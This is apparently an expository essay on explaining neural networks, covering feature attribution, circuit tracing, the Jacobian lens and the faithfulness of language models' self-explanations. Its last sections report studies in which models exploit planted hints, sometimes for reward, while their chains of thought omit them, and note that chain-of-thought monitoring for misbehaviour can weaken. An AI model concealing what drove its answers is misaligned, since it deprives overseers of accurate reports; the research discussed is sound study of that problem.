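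The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that "Explanations must be wrong", in a passage that Páez quotes. She argues that an explanation that completely matched the original model would equal it, making the original unnecessary. This is a good argument about surrogates that stand in for a whole network, but it doesn't show that every explanation of a single output is false. An explanation can be very incomplete and still be correct. For example, "With grass instead of sand, the label would have been 'cow'" can be exactly true of one photograph.

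An intelligible explanation can also predict a system's outputs well while misdescribing how the system produces them. Suppose the classifier measures how yellow the lower half of the picture is. The rule that it labels deserts "camel" and meadows "cow" might then predict its output on 970 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, failing mainly on meadows where the grass has dried out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the rule has high behavioural faithfulness, because its outputs mostly match the network's, but lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. Simulatability measures how well someone can use an explanation to predict the system's outputs on other inputs, so it doesn't test those steps.

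Schirris and colleagues ran into this limit with their cancer network. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, written explanations of the network and descriptions of 132 pieces of tissue, and asked it to predict the network's scores. They rated its predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 pieces | The 29 with the most extreme scores |
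|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test exposed the nonsense and reversed explanations, but it couldn't distinguish a crude rule from a detailed account that makes several further claims. Some of those claims had already done badly in the sliding-window experiments. Schirris and colleagues suspect that sorting the scores into only "high" and "low" hid the difference. The test also used so few pieces of tissue that it could have missed a modest difference.

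Zerilli is less worried about mismatches as long as the explanation predicts the model's outputs well. Suppose a model scores prisoners on criminal history and age but not on race, which correlates with both in most datasets. An explanation that cites race might still predict the scores well, and Zerilli considers it somewhat misleading but valuable because it picks up a real pattern. That seems right for an auditor looking for unequal outcomes. The explanation is much less helpful to a prisoner who suspects that a mistake in his criminal record raised his score, because it directs him away from an error he could correct.

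### Are machines held to a double standard?

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody demands this of people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument as two premises and a conclusion:

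1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

The case for premise 1 is that the reasons people give don't reveal the processes behind their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed applicant than to an unshaven one. If asked to explain the decision, the credit checker would presumably talk about income. People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, and brain science is far from being able to identify the real causes.

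The case for premise 2 is that society manages well enough with such reasons. In his later article, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote, but recording the two or three considerations that persuaded most of them would be far more useful. Demanding more of machines may also keep accurate networks out of medicine and law in favour of simpler systems that make worse decisions. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind that people give one another.

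Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest the double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If they are right, this explains why many of us treat machines differently, but there might still be a good reason to do so.

Hill disputes premise 2 but does not dispute premise 1. He argues that human opacity is much the same from person to person and has been for a very long time. AI systems, however, differ in their data, designs and goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes could be almost anything.

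This matters because people judge one another's reasons against shared background knowledge. If a friend points at a distant animal on a beach and says "camel, I saw a hump", we can evaluate her reason without neuroscience because we know that she looked at the animal, that a horse with a bulky saddle might have fooled her, and that she doesn't call everything on sand a camel. If the classifier had produced the same sentence about the cow on sand, none of these assumptions would have been safe, and the last would have been false.

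Hill's own examples are more dramatic. Writers such as Nick Bostrom fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of carrying out its instructions, which no human official would do. Hill also expects AI to find new and better-hidden ways of discriminating. His claim that human processes are comparatively safe is the weakest part of the case, since human hunches have hidden a great deal of discrimination too. But the argument doesn't need that claim, because familiar biases are easier to look for than unfamiliar ones.

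Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as themselves. So his reply doesn't necessarily require seeing inside the network. Thorough testing on cows, camels and other animals in many settings would supply much of the missing background knowledge about this classifier, at least until someone retrained it.

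The cases also differ in access. An investigator with a copy of a network can rerun it on the same input as often as she likes, changing one thing each time, which nobody can do with a judge. It is fair to ask more of a machine when the extra information is easy to get and collecting it invades nobody's privacy.

Zerilli treats equal standards as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. He wants deeper explanations when a system malfunctions, when the simple explanation fails to predict, and sometimes when the system's reason makes no sense to anyone. One system learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. "The patient has asthma" would faithfully explain a low risk score, but it would be a terrible reason to send the patient home.

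A post on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues that public agencies' decisions should still be held to the human standard. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language. This works well if an official has considered the case. An official who just passes on a network's score can only guess at the reasons for it, and somebody would have to test that guess on the network.

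## Explanations from inside the trained network

Researchers can probe a network from outside, by changing its input, or from inside, by tracing its computation. Changing the input takes much less effort and works on any model, but it is easy to read too much into the results.

### One score per feature

Feature attribution gives each feature of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Yin and Neubig's method of erasing words is a simple version. A more elaborate one uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. For feature $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features, it is

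$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to them. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

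Suppose a model refuses a loan if the applicant has a missed payment or an unverified address, and this applicant has both. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If the missed payment comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the address has already caused a refusal, so the missed payment adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore one half, and so is the address's, by the same reasoning.

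The scores assign half of the refusal to each flag, but removing either flag alone does not change the decision. An applicant who reads these scores, verifies her address and applies again will be refused again.

A second lender's model refuses only applicants with both flags. The missed payment changes the decision only if it comes second, so each flag again gets one half.

| | No flags | Missed payment only | Unverified address only | Both flags | Shapley value of each flag when both are present |
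|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1/2 |
| Second lender | approve | approve | approve | refuse | 1/2 |

At the second lender, fixing either problem would get her the loan. Nobody could tell from the scores which lender had produced them.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its average output on some set of baseline inputs. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is fairly rich and includes functions made of many straight pieces. Then, for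 any score and any way the output could depend on a feature near the input, the class contains a model that has exactly that dependence and for which the method gives the feature exactly that score.

A model with only one feature shows why. If it gives the applicant's income a risk score of 0.7 and the baseline income a score of 0.2, completeness alone forces the attribution to be 0.5. But the curve between the two incomes can take any shape, so risk may be rising or falling at the applicant's income. Someone who has only the 0.5 can do no better than guess at random whether earning slightly more would help her.

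This is a worst case. The theorem shows that an attribution score can't rule out this behavior, but it doesn't show that the networks people train in practice behave this way.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that failure on complicated functions is not very surprising, and proves a separate impossibility result for extremely simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features. In the loan example, giving the pair of flags its own score makes the two lenders' models distinguishable. The first model is exactly 1 for each flag and −1 for the pair, while the second is 0 for each flag and 1 for the pair. But the number of possible groups doubles with every extra feature, so for a photograph or a long prompt a method has to choose a few of them. In *Sum-of-Parts*, the network learns which groups to use during training.

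### Breaking activity into features

Attribution to inputs leaves out every step between the input and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, describes a way to identify some of these steps.

Their method is for transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that all later layers can read.

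Single neurons are a poor basis for an explanation because they often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. At each layer, it reads the residual stream, activates units called features, and uses them to reconstruct the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later layers. Its loss function penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity, which tends to keep the number of active features small. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

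Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that computes with features but only roughly matches the original. On a test set that excluded predictions that were easy for the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as that model half the time.

To study one output, the researchers repair the copy for that prompt by adding back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms and freezing the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The repaired copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the repair guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

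Freezing attention also makes the arithmetic simple. The direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them. All the influences on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature switches on if that total passes a threshold. Drawing every feature as a dot and every influence as an arrow gives what Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. It also has dots for the words of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs.

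### How a model wrote "DAG"

In one worked example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably had to build the acronym rather than recall it.

The graph has three main paths, one for each remaining letter. Features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right position, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. All three paths lead to features that raise the score of "DAG" as a whole. Features that represent being inside an acronym, or inside one that already starts with N, also raise that score.

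Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say DAG" feature has a threshold of 2 and gets 1.2 from the D path, 0.9 from the A path and 0.8 from the G path. The total is 2.9, so the feature switches on. Without the D path, the total would be 1.7 and the feature would stay off.

Researchers can test predictions like this on the original model by pushing its activations along or against a feature's direction and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results across prompts were "generally qualitatively consistent" with their graphs, with some deviations. This is the evidence that matters, because it comes from the original model rather than the repaired copy. The test is fairly loose, though, since a change in the predicted direction counts in the graph's favour even if its size is wrong.

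The graph works well for answering some contrastive questions. If somebody asks why the model wrote "DAG" rather than "DAT", the path from "Group" to G is a good answer, and it is easy to check by changing "Group" to "Team".

### What the graph leaves unexplained

In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters by affecting which positions the model attends to. Their method can't confirm this, because the graph records what information attention moved between positions but not why. This is a serious gap in an explanation of how the model forms acronyms, which should include how it finds the words whose letters it still needs.

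The error terms have no incoming arrows, so whatever the transcoder failed to capture enters the graph from nowhere.

The diagrams are also large. About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the dots and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but it often still leaves hundreds of dots and tens of thousands of arrows. The account with three paths is a simplified diagram, in which researchers have grouped similar features and named the groups. A reader therefore sees the network only after the transcoder has approximated the MLPs, pruning has discarded part of the result, and people have interpreted the rest.

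Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well the method would explain an output that somebody else asked about. When Anthropic released the software, it claimed only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

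### Reading and swapping intermediate concepts

A newer Anthropic method gives up the graph and asks a narrower question: which words is the network disposed to say, at this point in its processing, whether or not it ends up saying them? Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, answer it with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

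$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The derivative gives the effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects the network's general dispositions and not the use it makes of a concept in one particular text. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$, and then applying the network's usual last step, produces a ranked list of words.

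Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. "Spider" appears in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the strength of the "spider" direction for that of the "ant" direction and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. The model then answers 6.

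Gurnee and colleagues repeated this swap on 50 questions with a known unspoken middle step. It made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap failed in at least 30% of trials on each model, even though the questions were picked for their clear structure. They attribute part of this to the lens's vocabulary, which covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

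Swapping the middle step ("spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal before the answer. If swapping "spider" changed the answer only because the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment compares the lens's directions with the rest of a concept's representation. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the full representation of the middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few of the lens's words could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the expressible part fixed, so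 that the swap couldn't alter that part later in the network, the answer changed in 6% of trials.

These results show unusually directly what an output depended on, but using the lens without the interventions can mislead. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" or its equivalent appeared in the lens about equally often whichever task the model was doing, so its presence didn't show that the output depended on it.

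The lens can also miss a reason that does exist. A model that wraps its text at a fixed width has to track the length of each line, but numbers appear in the lens only if someone asks about the length. An auditor who searched the lens for the reason behind a line break would find nothing.

Even a relevant readout is only a list. It may include "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how the model relates them.

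### Several circuits for one behaviour

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on these findings before publication. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a strange output than for confirming them.

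Nanda's team worked with Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. On questions with a middle step, swapping that step had some effect on the model's answer, but swapping the answer itself always had a larger one. This matters because Nanda describes a rival account of how a model might complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The obvious mechanism is a chain from champagne to France to Paris. But the model might instead get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and, in parallel, a "capital city" direction from the rest of the sentence, then add the two, which would also produce "Paris". Since "France" and "Paris" would share the Frenchness, swapping "France" could change the answer even if the model never worked out the country as a separate step.

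The Claude results are evidence against the rival account there, because swapping the country in the middle layers worked better than swapping the capital. Nanda thinks his questions for Qwen were probably too easy and included pairs related in this way. So for some of those questions, "first it identified the country" can be the wrong explanation even when the middle concept is present and intervening on it changes the answer.

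The same problem can arise in a much smaller network. Two hidden neurons are enough to make the first lender's decisions if each switches on when the applicant has either flag, and the network refuses the loan when at least one neuron is on. Someone looking for the circuit responsible could delete the second neuron, find that the network still makes the right decision for every applicant, and conclude that the first neuron is the mechanism. Someone who deleted the first neuron instead would have equally good evidence that the mechanism is the second. Someone who deleted each neuron separately would see no change either time, and might conclude that neither does anything. Either neuron can produce a refusal without the other, just as either flag can.

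In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues systematically investigated whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation. They used very small networks that compute logical functions, so that they could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit can have several interpretations, and several algorithms can fit the same network.

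The methods used on large models also leave room for choice. Ameisen and colleagues say researchers could build their graphs from a different kind of transcoder, or even from plain neurons, and still learn something useful. The same "DAG" could then have several graphs made of different parts. Gurnee and colleagues note that there are more lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no single correct way to write an activation as a combination of them. They get a definite list by allowing only a small number of words, and they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

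So even somebody who can read every weight still has to decide how to divide the computation into parts and what to call them.

How serious this problem is depends on what the competing accounts disagree about. A graph in neurons and a graph in features may describe the same process at different levels of detail. In the tiny network, each researcher has found a real part of the mechanism and is wrong only in claiming that it is the whole mechanism. Deleting both neurons together would show this. The chain and the parallel sum do contradict each other, but they predict different results for some interventions, so an experiment can favour one. However, researchers have to think of both accounts before running that experiment, and in a large model nobody can list all the candidates as Méloux and colleagues did.

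Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. For someone who only wants to predict and steer a model, any explanation that makes this possible may be enough. It probably isn't enough for someone who wants to know why the model rejected her loan application, because two explanations that agree on her case may imply different things about what to change.

### Networks as organisms

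In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook favor this line of research over matching a separate explanation method to each situation. They argue that people should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Biologists break a function into smaller functions, find the parts that carry them out, intervene on those parts and revise their account until different kinds of evidence agree.

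One example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. When a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. An attribution method could correctly highlight the label without explaining why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers examined the network and found neurons that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these neurons makes it easy to understand the mistake and to predict that other labels will also fool CLIP.

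Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, Olah's team generated an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families, then traced the connections backwards from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. Earlier neurons detected simple edges, later ones combined these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combined those.

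The team then tried to disprove their explanation. The neurons responded to natural photographs as expected, but they might have been detecting a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. So the team tested artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the colour or filling. Finally, although the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, the team had described its design well enough for one member to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to test images very much as the original did.

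Rebuilding is a much higher standard than a few successful interventions, and it is the best answer in the literature so far to the worry about rival circuits. It doesn't strictly prove that no other description would work, but the design came from the trained network's connections, and the team had looked for a rival and tested it.

But they explained only a capability of one component. Nobody can tell from the curve circuit why InceptionV1 gave a particular photograph its label. Kästner and Crook wouldn't see this as a failure, because they accept that simpler methods are enough to explain some single outputs. They want mechanistic explanations chiefly to understand how a system works as a whole and what it will do with inputs nobody has tried.

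By that measure, an attribution graph for one prompt is only a start. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections that hold across all prompts directly from the replacement model's weights. Interference between weights often made these connections harder to interpret than the graphs, but the team was able to interpret those used to add small numbers.

Kästner and Crook reply to several objections:

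- **Large models have too many parameters.** GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers look for patterns, which recur throughout a network, and needn't go down to every parameter.
- **People may lack the concepts to describe what networks learn.** Scientists often have to invent concepts, and Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that networks contain anything too alien for people to grasp.
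- **Biologists don't understand the brain either.** Researchers know a network's architecture, training data and weights, and can carry out any intervention on it with perfect precision, which no neuroscientist can do.
- **The work is too slow to keep up with new models.** Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one model will carry over to others. They add that a slow requirement could be useful, as it would give politics time to react before risky systems come into use.

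The reply about the brain is convincing on the question of access, though it assumes that researchers have the training data, which outsiders usually don't. The circuit-tracing results suggest that lack of access is no longer what limits the work. Anthropic's researchers had complete access to Claude 3.5 Haiku and could run any experiment they liked, but most of their attempts still did not produce a satisfying explanation.

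Nanda's replication on Qwen was a small test of whether the findings carry over to another model. The results involving several languages and a task with typing errors held up, but the findings about planning a rhyme and doing arithmetic in stages did not. Nanda thinks mistakes by his own team or Qwen's weaker abilities could be the reason.

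## Explanations the system gives of itself

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave some answer simply ask it. The reply is a self-explanation, which is a system's account, in words, of its own output. Anyone can get one without access to the model's weights, and can ask follow-up questions.

### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Since each new token depends on the text before it, the reasoning can affect the answer. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually in a block separate from the final reply.

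An explanation requested after an answer can't have influenced that answer. If a chatbot returns 42 and the user asks why, the network processes the conversation, including the "42", and generates a likely continuation. If a different random seed had produced 73, it would presumably have generated an explanation for 73 just as readily.

A chain of thought may or may not influence the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Experimenters can check which route mattered by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably wasn't needed. A changed answer shows that the reasoning had some influence, though it may still leave out other things that mattered.

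### Why a convincing account is weak evidence

Language models learn to explain from text in which people explain human decisions, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out. Such text contains good reasons for suspecting heart disease and good reasons for ruling it out. A model can therefore write a sensible paragraph in favour of either verdict, whatever its network responded to. (People also give plausible reasons that had little to do with their decisions.)

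Chen and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by what it implies about other questions. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was a poor guide to the model's behavior. In their tests on 2023 models, explanations often failed this way, and the more plausible ones were no more reliable.

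*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where a model's written reasoning must be incomplete. In one experiment, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions to bias GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards a particular option. The models often picked it and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong, without mentioning the order. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In other cases, a model makes an error in an intermediate step of a maths problem but still ends with the right answer, so it must have corrected the error or recalled the answer without writing that down.

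### The simulatability test

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measure how much the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. With a medical question, their test works as follows:

1. The model under study reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
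2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the first answer, but not the explanation. It predicts what the model under study will say about the other patient.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The model under study answers the question about the other patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

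The researchers repeat this over many pairs and compute the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The score is the rise in the predictor's accuracy divided by the largest possible rise. For Claude Opus 4.5, predictors were right 74.0% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. They gained 7.4 points out of a possible 26, for a score of about 28%. A score of 0 would mean the explanations made no difference, and a negative score would mean they made predictions worse.

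The predictor has to predict the model's output rather than solve the problem itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the same score and tells its predictor to do this, but such instructions may not be enough. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of separate text classifiers. The predictors scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the class names, although the researchers had balanced the test so that always giving the correct class would score 50%. Adding explanations changed few predictions, and telling the predictors to simulate the classifier generally made their predictions less accurate.

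Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without explanations leaves only the accuracy that the self-explanation adds. But a good explanation will score too low if the predictor doesn't use it.

### A positive result

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions. In six of the seven datasets, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether they have diabetes, earn over $50,000 or will soon leave a job. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chooses whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors. They also randomly varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering, so the study doesn't test only after-the-fact explanations.

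| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models. The first two rows have the lowest and highest scores in the study, and the highest belongs to a fairly small model. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

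To test whether any reasonable explanation of the same answer would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the best GPT-5 models, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 points in the other families.

One pair of questions shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Sonnet also cited low pay, an entry-level position, age and education. The researchers then described an employee with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got both models' answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and wrong when they had the other model's.

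Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is real but small, since an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. It also needn't involve anything like introspection. A network that relies heavily on an employee's time at the company when it answers may do so again when it writes about the employee, because it uses the same weights for both.

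Some of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' bias toward predicting a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, the three weaker predictors wrongly predicted a change in 30 to 39% of cases, and explanations reduced this to 14 to 20%. An explanation might do that just by making the original answer sound firm. The two stronger predictors had less of this bias, and explanations improved their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

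Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations in the Qwen models' replies with the models' chains of thought, which they could read in full. The explanations helped predictors more than the chains of thought did. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the important parts harder to find. So text that helped produce an answer can be less useful as an explanation than a short summary.

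Scores also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Depending on the model, between 5 and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little too strong because the count includes any cases that all five would have got wrong anyway.

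### When the model is inconsistent

Some of these failures would occur with a correct explanation too, because a model's answers can vary between runs. If a model answers "yes" to the same question on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest, even a perfect observer can predict a single run correctly only 80% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues measured this by putting the same questions to two models many times and calculating the score of an imaginary predictor that always names the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations had scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations had scored 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The paper also gives a figure of 5 to 15% for the Qwen family, which fits these ceilings only as a share of all predictions, not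 of failures.

So most of the unfaithfulness remains even when a model answers consistently. An ideal self-explanation would also admit that the answer could have been different, but Mayne and colleagues never saw a model report its uncertainty accurately. GPT-5.2 once said it was choosing between two crashes "arbitrarily", but the test runs each question only once, so it can't check such a claim.

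### Hints that go unmentioned

Most of the negative evidence comes from a different test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known study of this kind. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones.

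Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. Even on the same responses, two scoring procedures gave average rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. These rates are therefore poor estimates of a model's general honesty, but every version of the test found many omissions.

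How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young's models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

A user who sees only the final reply learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression. A more innocent reading is that the prompts asked only for an answer, not for everything that influenced it, though the user is uninformed either way.

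These findings matter for developers who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that such monitoring is less reliable with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor.

### How both findings can be true

The two tests measure different things. Mayne and colleagues vary ordinary facts about a case, such as a patient's age, and average over thousands of pairs. The hint test looks only at cases where one planted factor changed the answer, and checks whether the model mentioned that factor. A model that describes its use of age and chest pain quite well but never mentions the professor could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

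Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint often makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to omit a lot. They also show that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives option C a probability of 0.1 without the hint. If the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, the probability rises to 0.3, so the hint's direct effect is 0.2. If they instead remove the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote with it, the probability is 0.4, so the effect through the reasoning is 0.3.

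In the experiments with the professor hint on three small models, the hint's effect through the reasoning was above zero on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. In those cases the reasoning contributed to the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen. But when the hint was a tag that contained the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which looks much more like rationalisation.

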